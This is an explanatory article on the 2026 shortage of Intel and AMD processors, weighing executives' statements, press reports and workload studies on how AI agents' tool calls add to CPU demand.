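# How demand from AI agents contributed to the 2026 shortage of Intel and AMD processors

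## What are CPUs, and who makes the ones in short supply?

In March 2026 AMD and Intel both told investors that AI was increasing demand for their central processing units (CPUs), the main general-purpose chips in PCs and servers. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said demand had "far exceeded" her expectations, according to Tom's Hardware's *‘CPUs are cool again,' Intel and AMD reporting spikes in CPU demand* (2026). PC Gamer's *CPU shortage is getting more serious day by day* cites a Nikkei Asia report from later that month that CPU orders were taking 8 to 12 weeks instead of one or two, and that prices were 10–15% higher on average. Server CPUs were still short on 29 October, when Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said he was "disappointed" that the company had not met demand, according to Martin's *Intel's CEO Is ‘Disappointed' It Couldn't Meet ‘Strong' CPU Demand* (2026).

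### CPUs and GPUs

A CPU runs a computer's operating system and its ordinary programs, such as a browser, a database or a web server. It has multiple cores, and each core works through its own list of instructions at billions of steps a second. The result of one step can decide which step comes next, so CPUs are well suited to most software, which is full of decisions and interruptions.

A GPU (graphics processing unit) is much less flexible than a CPU, but it has thousands of simpler arithmetic units that apply the same operation to many numbers at once. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images, where every pixel needs much the same calculation. Large AI models need the same kind of arithmetic, because running a language model consists mostly of multiplying very large tables of numbers. A CPU can do those multiplications too, but far more slowly.

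A GPU server also needs a CPU to start the operating system, take requests off the network, fetch data from storage, pass work to the GPUs and send back the answer. This CPU is called the host CPU, or head node CPU. For example, *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (Kovar, 2026) reports that OpenAI chose AMD's EPYC "Turin" processors as host CPUs for its first custom AI chips.

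Other servers contain no GPUs. Websites, payroll systems and databases ran on CPU-only servers long before the AI boom, and they still do. AMD now offers a design for a whole cabinet of CPU-only servers, which Kovar describes as holding up to 144 of AMD's newest "Venice" processors, with nearly 74,000 threads in total. A thread is one stream of instructions that a core can work on, so each Venice processor handles about 512 streams at a time, compared with a few dozen at most for a desktop processor.

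AI companies buy both kinds of server. An AI agent is a language model run in a loop, where it plans, calls tools, reads the results and continues until a task is done. In a tool call, the agent runs something outside the model, such as a program, a search or a database query. The model usually runs on GPUs, and the tools mostly run on CPUs, which may be in the same server as the GPUs or in a CPU-only server elsewhere in the building.

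Not all demand for host CPUs comes from agents. A company that buys GPU servers to run a plain chatbot or train a model also buys host CPUs. GPU servers accounted for $87.4 billion of the $166.3 billion spent on servers worldwide in the second quarter of 2026, according to the market-research firm IDC (Stolarski, Seminara and Fernandez, 2026).

### Server CPUs and PC CPUs

Intel's server CPUs are called Xeon, and AMD's are called EPYC. Their main PC lines are Intel Core and AMD Ryzen. A server CPU has more cores than a PC CPU, connects to much more memory, and has to run around the clock for years. It also costs far more, so a fairly small number of chips can matter a lot to both companies.

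Server chips made up a little over a tenth of the processors shipped in the third quarter of 2026. Jon Peddie Research's *Third-quarter client CPU shipments declined* (2026) reports shipments of 8.13 million server CPUs. Tom's Hardware's *Intel reclaims overall CPU market share for the first time since 2025* gives Jon Peddie Research's total for x86 processors, the family that Intel and AMD make, as 68.93 million. Yet Intel's data centre group took in $7.3 billion that quarter, compared with $8.1 billion for its PC chip group, according to Xinhua's *Intel Q3 revenue rises 21 pct, net income falls 18 pct* (2026). AMD's data centre products brought in $8.5 billion, or 64% of its revenue, though Kovar's figure includes GPUs as well as CPUs.

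Tom's Hardware notes that over several generations Intel and AMD have moved their PC and server processors onto shared core designs, partly so that silicon unfit for a data centre can still go into a PC. Because the designs are shared, shifting production towards servers can leave less for PCs.

### From wafer to buyer

CPUs are made on wafers, thin discs of silicon about 30 centimetres across. A factory builds up the circuits layer by layer over hundreds of steps, then cuts the wafer into separate pieces called dies. This typically takes around three months, a period called the cycle time, so a company that starts extra wafers today will not have extra chips to sell until the next quarter at the earliest.

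Each factory line runs a particular process node, a generation of manufacturing technology. Intel's main nodes in 2026 were, from oldest to newest, Intel 7, Intel 3 and Intel 18A. The numbers are brand names and no longer measure any part of the chip. Engineers design a processor for one node, and moving it to another means redoing much of the design, so spare capacity on one node is little help in making chips designed for another. Intel's Xeon 6 server chips use Intel 3, while its Core Series 3 PC chips use 18A, according to Intel's *1Q2026 Earnings Call* (2026). Some nodes make both server and PC chips. Intel 7 lines produce older Xeons and older Core chips, and 18A lines also produce the new Xeon 6+ server chips.

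The share of dies that work is called the yield, and it affects a factory's output as much as the number of wafers does. If a wafer has room for 100 dies and the yield rises from 60% to 75%, the factory gets 75 good chips from it instead of 60, a quarter more, without buying new machines.

Yield also depends on size. In the simplest textbook model, defects land on the wafer at random, and the chance that a die escapes them all is

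Y = e^(−A×D)

where A is the area of the die and D is the average number of defects per unit of area. Take 0.2 defects per square centimetre. A die of one square centimetre then has an 82% chance of working, and a die of four square centimetres only 45%. Large server processors would suffer badly from this, so both companies now build them from several smaller dies and join the pieces afterwards.

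A packaging plant joins the dies and mounts them on a substrate, a layered board that connects the silicon's microscopic contacts to the much larger ones on the computer's circuit board. In the latest Xeons, Intel links neighbouring dies through small pieces of silicon embedded in the substrate, a technique it calls EMIB. Chipmakers can't sell a good die without a substrate, so a substrate shortage can limit output even when wafer production goes well.

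Many finished processors go to PC and server brands such as Dell, HP and Lenovo, known as original equipment manufacturers (OEMs), which put them into machines and sell those to businesses and households. Contract manufacturers, or ODMs, build machines to another company's order. The largest cloud companies, known as hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta among them), often buy servers straight from an ODM. They also negotiate directly with Intel and AMD over processors.

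The lead time is the wait between ordering a chip and receiving it. When orders exceed output, lead times grow, and the supplier has to decide how to divide scarce chips among its products and customers, which is called allocation. Allocation explains why two buyers can give opposite accounts of the same shortage. An executive at an American firm that assembles Intel systems for businesses told Martin in October that he had not seen the shortages Intel described. He suspected that brands such as Dell and Supermicro had secured suitable allocations for customers like his, who order to a forecast. He said hyperscalers instead ask for everything a supplier has, and then for more.

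According to a source in *Memory and CPU supply gaps threaten server shipments in 3Q26* (Lee, 2026), some companies in the server supply chain were reluctant even to discuss shortages because they feared suppliers would send their chips to other buyers. Public complaints therefore don't reliably show which companies were short of chips.

### Intel's factories and AMD's supplier

Intel designs its processors and makes most of them in its own factories. It can increase output by starting more wafers, raising the yield or shortening the cycle time. In July, Tan credited all three for output that beat the company's internal targets, according to Intel's *CEO/CFO Earnings Call Comments* (2026). Owning the factories gives Intel priority on their production lines, but when a line falls behind, no other manufacturer can simply take over a chip designed for an Intel node.

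Intel also relies on outside suppliers. It buys substrates from other firms and has ordered some PC silicon from Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), including the dies that hold the cores of its Core Ultra 200S desktop processors.

AMD designs its chips but owns no wafer factories, so it pays TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, to produce them. This spares AMD the cost of building factories and gives it access to TSMC's most advanced manufacturing processes. But AMD has to reserve capacity alongside TSMC's other customers, who include Apple and Nvidia, the leading maker of AI GPUs. In November, an analyst asked Su whether demand would exceed supply if AMD could get more components. According to Kovar, she spoke of working with suppliers on wafers, substrates, advanced packaging and memory, nearly all of which AMD buys from other companies.

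### Market shares

Published estimates of server CPU market share differ widely, mostly because analysts count different things. In a January 2026 report cited by Reuters, the bank UBS put Intel's share at about 60% in 2025, down from over 90% in 2019, and AMD's at more than 20%, up from around 5%. The Reuters story, published by RTÉ as *Intel, AMD notify customers in China of lengthy waits for CPUs* (2026), does not specify whether UBS was counting chips or revenue.

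Mercury Research, a firm that tracks processor shipments, publishes both counts, but only for x86 chips. x86 is the instruction set, or set of basic commands, that Intel and AMD processors share. Most alternatives use a different one, called Arm. HotHardware's *AMD Surges To 36% Desktop CPU Share* gives Mercury's figures for the end of 2025. For early 2026, the unit figures come from HotHardware and the revenue figures from Tom's Hardware's *AMD reaches 46% of server x86 CPU revenue* (2026). The newest count, for the third quarter of 2026, comes from Lilly's *AMD Snatches More Server CPU Share As Intel Rallies In Desktop Market* (2026). Where Mercury's figure covers only one of the two companies, the table gives the other the remainder.

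| Period | Analyst | What the share measures | Intel | AMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | UBS | Server CPUs, basis not stated | about 60% | above 20% |
| Q4 2025 | Mercury | x86 server CPUs, units | 71.2% | 28.8% |
| Q4 2025 | Mercury | x86 server CPUs, revenue | 58.7% | 41.3% |
| Q1 2026 | Mercury | x86 server CPUs, units | 66.8% | 33.2% |
| Q1 2026 | Mercury | x86 server CPUs, revenue | 53.8% | 46.2% |
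| Q3 2026 | Mercury | x86 server CPUs, units | 64.5% | 35.5% |

(Mercury's first-quarter report gave AMD 30% of units for the previous quarter, a point more than the table shows. A revision or a slightly different definition could account for that.)

UBS was probably counting units. Intel's revenue was only about 1.4 times AMD's at the end of 2025, so if Intel had 60% of revenue, AMD would have more than 40%, and their combined share would exceed 100%. Intel's unit sales were about 2.5 times AMD's, which roughly fits UBS's figures. UBS's 60% for Intel is still lower than Mercury's 71.2%, but the difference disappears if UBS included Arm chips and they made up about 15% of the total, because 71.2% of the other 85% is 60.5%. This is a reconstruction, and UBS may have calculated the shares differently.

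In early 2026, AMD shipped a third of x86 server CPUs but collected nearly half the revenue. Tom's Hardware attributes this to AMD's higher average prices and the popularity of its models with the most cores. Mercury's percentages imply that the average AMD server chip sold for roughly 1.7 times as much as the average Intel one.

During a shortage, when buyers will take almost anything available, market share depends at least as much on which company can ship as on which products buyers prefer. In the first quarter of 2026, Intel's server shipments were roughly flat from a year earlier while AMD's rose strongly, according to the Mercury commentary that HotHardware quotes. Some of AMD's gain may therefore reflect Intel's supply trouble rather than a change in buyers' preferences.

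Intel's lead is wider in PCs, where it had 69.7% of x86 processors by units in the second quarter of 2026 and AMD had 30.3%, according to HotHardware's *AMD Hits Record x86 Market Share* (2026). Intel's share of PC and server processors combined fell below 70% that quarter for the first time since 1995, Mercury's president confirmed to Martin (2026) in *Intel's CPU Market Share Falls To 31-Year Low*.

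Mercury's percentages exclude the Arm processors that some cloud companies design for themselves and those that Nvidia pairs with its GPUs. Stolarski and colleagues put servers without x86 processors at 44.8% of server spending in the second quarter of 2026. That figure can make Intel and AMD's share of the CPU market look smaller than it is, because a GPU server with an Arm host CPU counts at its full price, most of which pays for the GPUs.

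## What did Intel, AMD and Nikkei report in early 2026?

Intel warned of a shortage five months before Nikkei Asia's story. When the company published its third-quarter results on 23 October, its finance chief, David Zinsner, said that "current demand is outpacing supply" and that he expected this to continue into 2026 (Intel, 2025). He named no product or region. In the same release, Tan credited AI with "accelerating demand for compute", but neither man mentioned agents. Intel's server revenue fell 1% from a year earlier, while its revenue from PC chips rose 5%.

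When Intel reported its next results on 22 January 2026, Zinsner said he expected "available supply" to reach its lowest level in the first quarter and start improving in the second.

In remarks that Intel published the same day, he said the company had filled orders partly from stock during the second half of 2025 and had now used up that stock. Intel had also begun to give more of its wafers to server chips in the third quarter, but the extra chips would not leave the factories until late in the first quarter of 2026. Intel would therefore have no reserve stock or extra server chips for most of that quarter.

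Intel's balance sheets fit this account. Its stock of finished goods fell 23%, from $3.60 billion at the end of September to $2.79 billion at the end of December. Over the same three months, the value of goods still in production rose 16%, to $7.84 billion. These totals cover everything Intel makes, so they don't show how many Xeons it had left.

The shortage affected both servers and PCs. Zinsner said in January that data centre revenue would have been "meaningfully higher" with more supply. Intel was reserving its own wafers for servers where it could and using more wafers from outside suppliers for PC chips. It forecast that PC revenue would fall more steeply than server revenue in the first quarter.

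Zinsner came close to describing AI agents when he explained the demand, though he didn't use the word. He said the world was moving from "human prompted requests" to "persistent and recursive commands" that computers send one another, with the CPU coordinating the traffic. He also said that newer CPUs use less power, which adds to demand by encouraging companies to replace old servers. Tan listed agentic AI, the industry's term for AI agents, among the uses that make x86 processors more important and among the kinds of work that Intel's AI chip strategy focuses on, but he did not link it to the shortage.

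### Reuters on waits in China

On 6 February, Reuters reported that Intel and AMD had told Chinese customers in the preceding weeks that server CPUs were in short supply. The story, which RTÉ carried, covers only server chips in China, which provides more than 20% of Intel's revenue. All its details about waits and prices come from unnamed sources.

Two of them said Intel was rationing its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeons, had a large backlog of orders for them, and was taking up to six months to deliver. Tan had called these chips "mainstream products" in January, although they are not Intel's newest for servers. One person said Intel's server prices in China had generally risen by more than 10%, though the increase varied by contract.

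Two people said AMD had told clients about supply constraints. Only one of them, a distributor who sells both server CPUs and memory, gave a figure, a wait of 8 to 10 weeks for some products.

The distributor also described demand that had little to do with agents. When memory prices began to rise in China in late 2025, customers bought CPUs earlier so that they could buy memory for the same servers before it became more expensive. Such orders lengthen the queue even if the buyer needs no more computing power than before. Reuters also listed agents among the causes, but did not attribute that explanation to any of its sources or to either company.

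Intel said that AI had led to strong demand for "traditional compute" and that it expected "inventory at lowest level in Q1". Its January wording was slightly different, referring to available supply, which includes chips fresh from the factory as well as the stock a company already holds. AMD said it had increased its supply and was "confident in our ability to meet customer demand globally", citing its agreements with suppliers and its partnership with TSMC.

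### What Su and Zinsner said in March

Intel and AMD next discussed the shortage at a Morgan Stanley investor conference in San Francisco. Su spoke on 3 March, according to AMD's *Morgan Stanley Technology, Media & Telecom Conference* (2026), and Zinsner spoke the next day, according to Quartr's *Intel (INTC) Morgan Stanley Technology, Media & Telecom Conference 2026 summary* (2026). Both were discussing overall demand, not demand in one country. Tom's Hardware presumed they meant data centre chips.

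Su attributed the demand to inference, which means running a trained AI model rather than training one. PC Gamer's *AMD's CPU division is booming* quotes her as saying that AMD was seeing "significant CPU demand, frankly, as a result of the inference demand picking up". An agent uses inference every time its model plans a step or reads a result, but ordinary chatbots use inference too, so her statement doesn't show how much of the demand came from agents.

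She also said that AMD's largest customers had been surprised and had told her the need for CPUs alongside AI was perhaps "under-forecasted" (Zuhair, *AMD Witnesses “Unexpected” CPU Demand From Customers as Agentic AI Accelerates Adoption*).

Su did bring up agents in the same session. She said that the infrastructure that agents need increases the overall need for computing, according to MarketBeat's automatically generated summary, *Advanced Micro Devices CEO Lisa Su Teases MI450 Ramp*. That need includes GPUs, memory and networking as well as CPUs. Her remark supports the idea that agents were adding to CPU demand, but it is a weaker claim than the headlines about "agentic AI" suggested.

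Zinsner's best-known remark was that "the CPU has become cool again this year". Tom's Hardware connected this to agents, which need CPUs to coordinate the heavy calculations that other chips do, but it did not quote Zinsner making that connection. Quartr summarises his explanation as AI workloads and "orchestration needs". Orchestration means directing work among models, programs and data sources. Agents need a lot of it, but so does a large chatbot service that routes millions of requests.

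Zinsner also said that some customers wanted long-term agreements to secure their supply, which suggests that they did not expect the shortage to pass quickly. He thought the shortfall would probably last until the end of the year while gradually easing, according to Stocktwits' *INTC Shares Rally On CFO Reassurance Over Strong Server Demand* (2026).

| Speaker | On inference or AI in general | On agents |
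|---|---|---|
| Lisa Su, AMD | Inference was causing "significant CPU demand" | Agents increase the overall need for computing (summary) |
| David Zinsner, Intel | AI workloads and orchestration were driving CPU demand (summary) | Agents need CPUs to coordinate other chips (reporter's paraphrase) |

AMD was more explicit in June, when its finance chief told a Bank of America conference that the pace of agent adoption was "tremendous" (AMD, 2026). The company had identified agents as a growing market the previous November but had not expected them to spread so fast. The finance chief said the surge in business use came in January, February and March, so agents probably accounted for some of what Su had called inference demand. However, AMD gave this explanation after the fact, and it benefits when investors expect the market for its chips to keep growing.

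### What Nikkei reported

Nikkei Asia, a Japanese business news outlet, reported that the shortage also affected PCs and buyers outside China. Wallstreetcn's *CPU Shortage Looms! Intel and AMD Prices to Rise 10%-15% Starting March* (2026) summarised the report on 25 March. According to Hofer's *This too* (2026), large PC makers such as HP and Dell noticed at the end of February that they could not get as many CPUs as they needed, and the shortfall then grew.

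The most widely repeated figure came from Nikkei, which reported that the average wait for a CPU had grown from one or two weeks to between 8 and 12 weeks, with some orders taking as long as six months. Hofer and other writers presented this as an average for the whole market. However, 3DTested quotes the passage and attributes it to "one server manufacturer executive", whom Nikkei did not name, and TechSpot also attributes the longer waits to a single server maker. The 8 to 12 weeks is therefore one person's estimate and may describe only that company's orders.

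The price figures are harder to interpret. PC Gamer quotes Nikkei as reporting "an average price hike of between 10% to 15%", with steeper rises for some models. Nikkei also reported that Intel and AMD had told clients they would raise prices on all CPU series, Intel from March and AMD from April.

Writers who summarised the story disagreed about whether prices had already risen by 10–15%. Hofer wrote that prices had risen by that much and that further increases were coming. According to heise online's *Processor shortage to become acute in the coming months*, Intel's prices had gone up by 10%, and an AMD increase of 10–15% was still under discussion. TechSpot described the 10–15% rise as a possibility.

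Intel confirmed part of this in a statement to Nikkei, saying it had told customers about "planned pricing updates on select products". It attributed these to sustained demand, higher component and material costs, and changes in the market. "Select products" is narrower than every series, and Intel did not give a percentage. Yang's *Intel confirms CPU price rises amid supply constraints, raising global hardware costs* reports that David Feng, a vice-president in Intel's PC chip group, also told the trade publication CRN that Intel was revising its quotes to computer makers in line with supply and demand.

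Jose Liao, who runs the systems business at the Taiwanese PC maker Asus, told Nikkei on the record that the "supply gap is indeed widening" and that he expected this to continue. He thought mid-range x86 chips would be hardest to get, because Intel was favouring high-end ones.

An unnamed executive at a gaming PC company was gloomier, telling Nikkei that Intel and AMD had both put server CPUs first and that PC makers would get far fewer CPUs in the second quarter than in the first. The executive feared that "even if we pay more we still cannot get more". PC Gamer and heise online both quote this passage.

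Retail prices for individual processors were mixed that month. Hofer reported for the online retailer Digitec Galaxus that its CPU prices were still stable. Intel was about to start selling two new desktop processors at $199 and $299, which PC Gamer considered notably low. But heise online found that the price of the Ryzen 5 5600, an older budget chip from AMD, had risen around 40%, from a low of under €80 to about €112. These prices don't contradict Nikkei's report, because its sources were mostly manufacturers that buy in bulk at negotiated prices.

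### How well the reports support one another

The evidence that Intel was short of chips is very strong. Its executives publicly acknowledged the shortage in October, January and March, and its global supply chain chief, Dave Guzzi, told CRN that shortages existed "across the board", as heise online reported. Executives have a reason to blame weak sales on too much demand rather than too little, but buyers independently described the same problem. Morningstar later estimated Intel's lost sales for the first quarter at $1 billion or more.

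There is less evidence of how long customers waited. Intel publicly confirmed the shortage but didn't give wait times, so the figures come from buyers and distributors.

| Reported by | Products and region | Wait | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters, in RTÉ | Fourth- and fifth-generation Xeons, China | Up to 6 months | Two unnamed people |
| Reuters, in RTÉ | Some AMD products, China | 8–10 weeks | One unnamed distributor |
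| Nikkei, in 3DTested | CPUs in general, no region given | 8–12 weeks on average | One unnamed server executive |
| Yang | Some Lenovo data centre products, no region given | Up to 6 months | Lenovo executives |

The six-month figure has the best support because Reuters's sources, Nikkei's sources and Lenovo all gave it, though each was describing the longest waits, not typical ones. Lenovo's executives were talking about deliveries of data centre products, which may include finished servers as well as chips. They blamed the waits on a surge in orders for GPU servers, which had used up the CPUs that go with them. That would be demand for host CPUs, and only some of that demand comes from agents.

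PC Gamer, heise online, Hofer, TechSpot and Yang all repeat Nikkei's report, so they do not independently confirm its estimate of 8 to 12 weeks. Reuters separately gave a similar estimate of 8 to 10 weeks for AMD, but only for some products in one country.

Nikkei's unnamed buyers also had interests of their own. A PC maker that plans to raise its prices gains from a widely reported chip shortage. But buyers who fear for their chip allocation have good reason to ask for anonymity. Liao's remarks matter because he said under his own name that supply was getting worse, although he gave no waiting time.

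Intel expected supply to improve from April, while the gaming PC executive expected it to get worse in the second quarter. Both could be right if Intel's total output rose while PC makers received fewer chips. That was possible because the wafers Intel had moved to server chips in 2025 were due to leave its factories around the end of March. Intel's January forecast of a sharper fall in PC revenue is consistent with this explanation, though it covered only the first quarter.

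AMD told Reuters in February that it was confident of meeting demand globally, although two of Reuters's sources said it had already warned clients of constraints. Less than four weeks later, Su acknowledged "supply tightness" and said AMD was well placed to meet "a large percentage of that demand", according to heise online's *Even AMD and Intel underestimated the AI boom*. She said the market had turned out bigger than AMD had forecast three or six months earlier, and that AMD was working with suppliers to expand capacity through 2026 and 2027.

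AMD's February statement could still have been true in a narrow sense, because it included no delivery date and a company can fill every order while making customers wait ten weeks. AMD may also have been thinking mainly of large customers with supply contracts, while the only waiting time for its chips in the Reuters story came from a distributor, who might well have had lower priority. But a reader who saw only the February statement would have thought the shortage was mostly Intel's problem, and by March Su was no longer promising to meet all the demand. Her remarks confirm that AMD was short of chips, but she did not say what percentage of demand it could meet.

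## Why does an AI agent need more CPU time than a chatbot?

A chatbot and an agent can run the same model on the same GPUs. A chatbot sends the model's output to the reader, but an agent's output is often a command that a computer then has to carry out, usually on a CPU.

### One coding task, step by step

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a program that misreads dates. The agent's framework, an ordinary program that runs the loop, starts a sandbox (an isolated container or virtual machine) with a copy of the code. The framework then sends the model the developer's request, instructions and a list of available tools.

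A host CPU converts this text into tokens, the numbered word fragments that language models work with. The GPU processes those tokens and produces new ones, one at a time, until it has written a command. The first command might search the code for every function that handles dates. The framework starts a process in the sandbox to run it. The search runs on a CPU and takes a fraction of a second. The framework then adds the results to the conversation and calls the model again.

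A few turns later, the model writes a change to one file and a command to run the tests. The GPU's part of the turn is then finished, and the CPU runs the tests, which may take anywhere from a second to several minutes. If they fail, the error messages go back to the model, which writes another change, and the tests run again. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer instead of another command.

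| Step | Main chip |
|---|---|
| Start the sandbox | CPU |
| Turn the conversation into tokens and queue it for the model | Host CPU |
| Process the conversation and write the next command | GPU |
| Read the command and start a process in the sandbox | CPU |
| Search files, edit code, compile it or run tests | CPU |
| Add the output to the conversation and call the model again | CPU |

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCgroup*, recorded 144 coding runs by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The agent read files mostly in the first 30% of a run and used shell commands most between 40% and 80%. It very often retried tests, and each retry makes the CPU run them again. With one model, 85% of runs ran the same test command at least three times in a row, and with the other model 97% did.

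The number of turns an agent takes varies a lot between tasks. *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (Choi, Park et al., 2026) reports an average of 7 turns per task on one set of coding problems and about 37 on another. In an experiment by Microsoft Azure and the University of Texas at Austin, one larger workload led to 580 model calls and 552 tool calls (Network World, *Agentic AI could force a rethink of enterprise AI server design*, 2026).

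The sandbox may run on the developer's own computer instead of in a data centre. Choi and colleagues note that coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI commonly call a remote model while running commands locally. The tests then use the PC's processor, and the only CPU work left for the data centre is the host CPU's. Some tool calls therefore don't add to demand for Xeon and EPYC chips.

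### A single chatbot answer

A plain chatbot question goes through the first part of this loop once. The host CPU converts the question into tokens and schedules it alongside other people's requests. The GPU generates the answer as tokens, and the CPU converts them into text. The CPU doesn't have to start a sandbox or run a separate program for the request. According to *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026), the serving system can treat a chatbot request as one self-contained call to the model.

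GPUs sit idle if the host CPU is late with the next batch of work. *Characterizing CPU-Induced Slowdowns in Multi-GPU LLM Inference* (2026) examines this problem. The CPU also converts text into tokens, which can take a noticeable part of a short wait. *CPU Micro-Architectural Characteristic Sensitivity Study on CPU-Side Agentic Task Latency* (Adiletta, Ji et al., 2026) cites an experiment in which this conversion took up to 49% of the time before the first token of the answer. In that case, the GPU could reuse earlier work on the same text and so had little left to do.

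An agent makes the host CPU repeat these chores on every turn, and its tool calls add more work. AMD's *Agentic AI Brings New Attention to CPUs in the AI Data Center* (March 2026) gives a similar explanation. It says training is well within a CPU's abilities, but agents are more demanding because the CPU also has to manage tool calls, requests to other software and searches of stored data. It includes no measurements of agents.

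Agents and chatbots overlap. A chatbot that searches the web before answering is making a tool call, so some chatbot questions also need extra CPU time.

### The Georgia Tech and Intel measurements

A team from Georgia Tech and Intel measured how much of an agent's end-to-end latency, the time from a request to its finished result, is spent running tools. The team posted the study in November 2025 and later revised it. Intel has an interest in the answer, but the experiments are specific enough for others to check.

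The researchers tested five workloads: a document-retrieval system, a coding agent, a chemistry agent, a web-search agent and Toolformer, a model trained to call simple tools such as calculators. They used two machines and models of up to 32 billion parameters, and ran each workload five times. One machine had a 64-core Intel server CPU and an Nvidia RTX Pro 6000 GPU. The other had a 72-core Nvidia Grace CPU and a stronger GPU, the Nvidia H200.

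Tools took 81% to 89% of the time in document retrieval. Toolformer spent only about 12% to 23% of its time outside the model. Coding fell between them, at 25% to 38% on the machine with the weaker GPU and up to 65% on the one with the stronger GPU.

The retrieval result depends heavily on how the system was built. It searched 115 gigabytes of web text, far too much for the GPU's memory, so the search ran on the CPU. It also used an exact search, which compares the question with every stored passage, because an earlier study had found that this led to more accurate answers than faster approximate methods. With an approximate search, retrieval would probably take a much smaller share of the total time. This workload is also closer to a chatbot that looks up documents than to an agent that plans its own steps.

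The coding result is more relevant to the agents that companies were adopting in 2026. A faster GPU shortens the model's part of the task, so tools take up a larger share of the time even if they run no faster. But the two machines also had different CPUs. When simultaneous coding requests doubled from 64 to 128, the average shell command took 1.53 times as long on the Intel chip and 1.94 times as long on Grace. Part of the gap between 38% and 65% could therefore come from the CPU rather than the GPU.

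The same test shows how crowding affects each side. Model calls slowed by only 6% on the H200 and 18% on the weaker GPU, because GPUs are good at handling many requests together. Shell commands compete for cores, and at 128 requests both machines had fewer cores than requests. (The team also proposed ways of scheduling the work to reduce this crowding.)

Chip companies have quoted this research in ways that make the effect look larger. Arm's *The agentic inflection point*, which promotes an Arm server CPU, cites a figure of 90.6% from Georgia Tech and labels it "Agentic latency from CPU ops". The label omits that this was a maximum, reported in the first version of the study. *Characterizing CPU-Induced Slowdowns in Multi-GPU LLM Inference* repeats the figure but keeps the words "up to".

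The revision changed little, since retrieval still reaches 89%. It matters more that Arm's page leaves out "up to", because readers would conclude that agents in general spend nine tenths of their time on CPU work. The revised study puts Toolformer below a quarter and coding at 65% at most.

### The May 2026 workload study

In *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, first posted in May, Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026) reached a rather different result. They ran Claude Code with two open models, Google's Gemma 4 (31 billion parameters) and Alibaba's Qwen3.6 (27 billion). The models ran on two Nvidia H100 GPUs. Each was tested with and without "thinking", a mode in which it writes out intermediate reasoning before it acts. The tasks came from five benchmarks covering data analysis, general research questions, software repair and command-line work.

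Tools took between 2% and 28.7% of the time, and the model took the rest. The tool share was highest on research questions that required fetching web pages. It reached about 18% on software repair and command-line tasks, and never exceeded 4% on one of the data benchmarks.

One author works for Intel, and AMD helped pay for the research. Neither company gains much from a finding that the GPU accounts for most of the wait, so it is hard to see their influence in the result.

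Yuan and colleagues also found that tool calls differ enormously from one another. Their average durations range from under a tenth of a second to a quarter of an hour:

| Tool call | Type of task | Average duration |
|---|---|---|
| Write or edit a file | Data analysis | Under 0.1 seconds |
| Run a shell command | Data analysis | 1.3–2.6 seconds |
| Run a shell command | Software repair | 11–16 seconds |
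| Fetch a web page (Gemma) | Research questions | 4–30 seconds |
| Hand work to a second agent | Research questions | 32 seconds to 15 minutes |

Even within one row, the average can be misleading. In software repair with Gemma's thinking mode, shell commands took 15.8 seconds on average, but three quarters of them finished in 4.3 seconds or less. A few very long commands raised the average. *SAGA* (2026) reports a similar pattern for agents in commercial use, where running a piece of code took 0.18 seconds at the median and 28 seconds at the 99th percentile. Counting tool calls is a poor way to estimate CPU time, because a quick file search and a full test suite each count as one call.

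The "tool time" in the last row of the table includes some time spent on GPU work. When Claude Code hands work to a second agent, Yuan and colleagues count that agent's whole run as a tool call by the first, even though the second agent also uses the model.

Choi and colleagues recorded agents that used Google's Gemini 3 Flash and replayed the recordings under different conditions. Tools took 39% of the time on average across three coding benchmarks. In the coding runs that Zheng and colleagues recorded, tools took 13% to 24% of the time, and starting the sandbox and the agent took another 31% to 48%.

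| Study | Models | Tools' share of coding time |
|---|---|---|
| Georgia Tech and Intel | Open models, up to 32 billion parameters | 25–38% with the weaker GPU, up to 65% with the stronger one |
| Yuan and colleagues | Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6 | Up to about 18% |
| Choi and colleagues | Gemini 3 Flash | 39% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5 and GLM-4.7-Flash | 13–24%, plus 31–48% for start-up |

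The large start-up share is probably not typical of a well-run cloud service. Most of it came from how one container program, Podman, prepared disk images averaging 3.5 gigabytes. A cloud company could avoid much of that delay by keeping sandboxes ready in advance.

The rest of the variation has several plausible causes. Thinking modes make the model write more before each command, which increases the GPU's share. With thinking on, 46% to 68% of the tokens Gemma produced were reasoning. The studies also used different coding problems, GPUs and numbers of simultaneous requests. For coding, a range of roughly 15% to 65% seems to reflect the evidence better than any single figure.

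All of these models are smaller or cheaper than the best ones available in late 2026. A larger model takes longer to write each command on the same hardware, which would reduce the tools' share. But companies run their largest models on more and faster GPUs, and a more capable agent may take on jobs with longer builds and tests. It isn't clear which effect is stronger.

### What a faster GPU changes

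The tools' share of a task's time depends heavily on how fast the GPU is. Suppose a task needs 60 seconds of model time and 40 seconds of tool time, and the two never overlap. The tools then take 40% of the total. If the company installs a GPU three times as fast, model time falls to 20 seconds, but tool time stays at 40. The task now takes 60 seconds, and the tools account for 67% of it.

| GPU | Model time | Tool time | Total | Tools' share |
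|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 s | 40 s | 100 s | 40% |
| 3 times as fast | 20 s | 40 s | 60 s | 67% |
| 10 times as fast | 6 s | 40 s | 46 s | 87% |

In general, if M is the original model time, T the tool time and s the number of times faster the new GPU is, then

tools' share = T / (M/s + T)

A GPU three times as fast makes this task only 1.67 times as fast, and no GPU could get it below 40 seconds. Speeding up one part of a job helps less and less as the other parts take up a larger share of the total time, an effect computer engineers call Amdahl's law.

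The CPU does the same amount of work per task in the last row as in the first, so the rise in the tools' share from 40% to 87% does not by itself increase demand for CPUs. Demand rises if people use the time saved to run more tasks. An agent working without a break would finish 36 of these tasks an hour with the original GPU and 60 with the one three times as fast, so its tools would do two thirds more work every hour.

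Choi and colleagues tested how a model's speed affects the benefit of extra CPU cores. They replayed coding tasks with the model's response times unchanged, doubled and tripled, and varied the number of cores available to the tools. A new request arrived every two seconds on average. At the original model speed, going from two cores to eight made the tasks 1.88 times as fast. When the model took three times as long to respond, the same increase made them only 1.09 times as fast.

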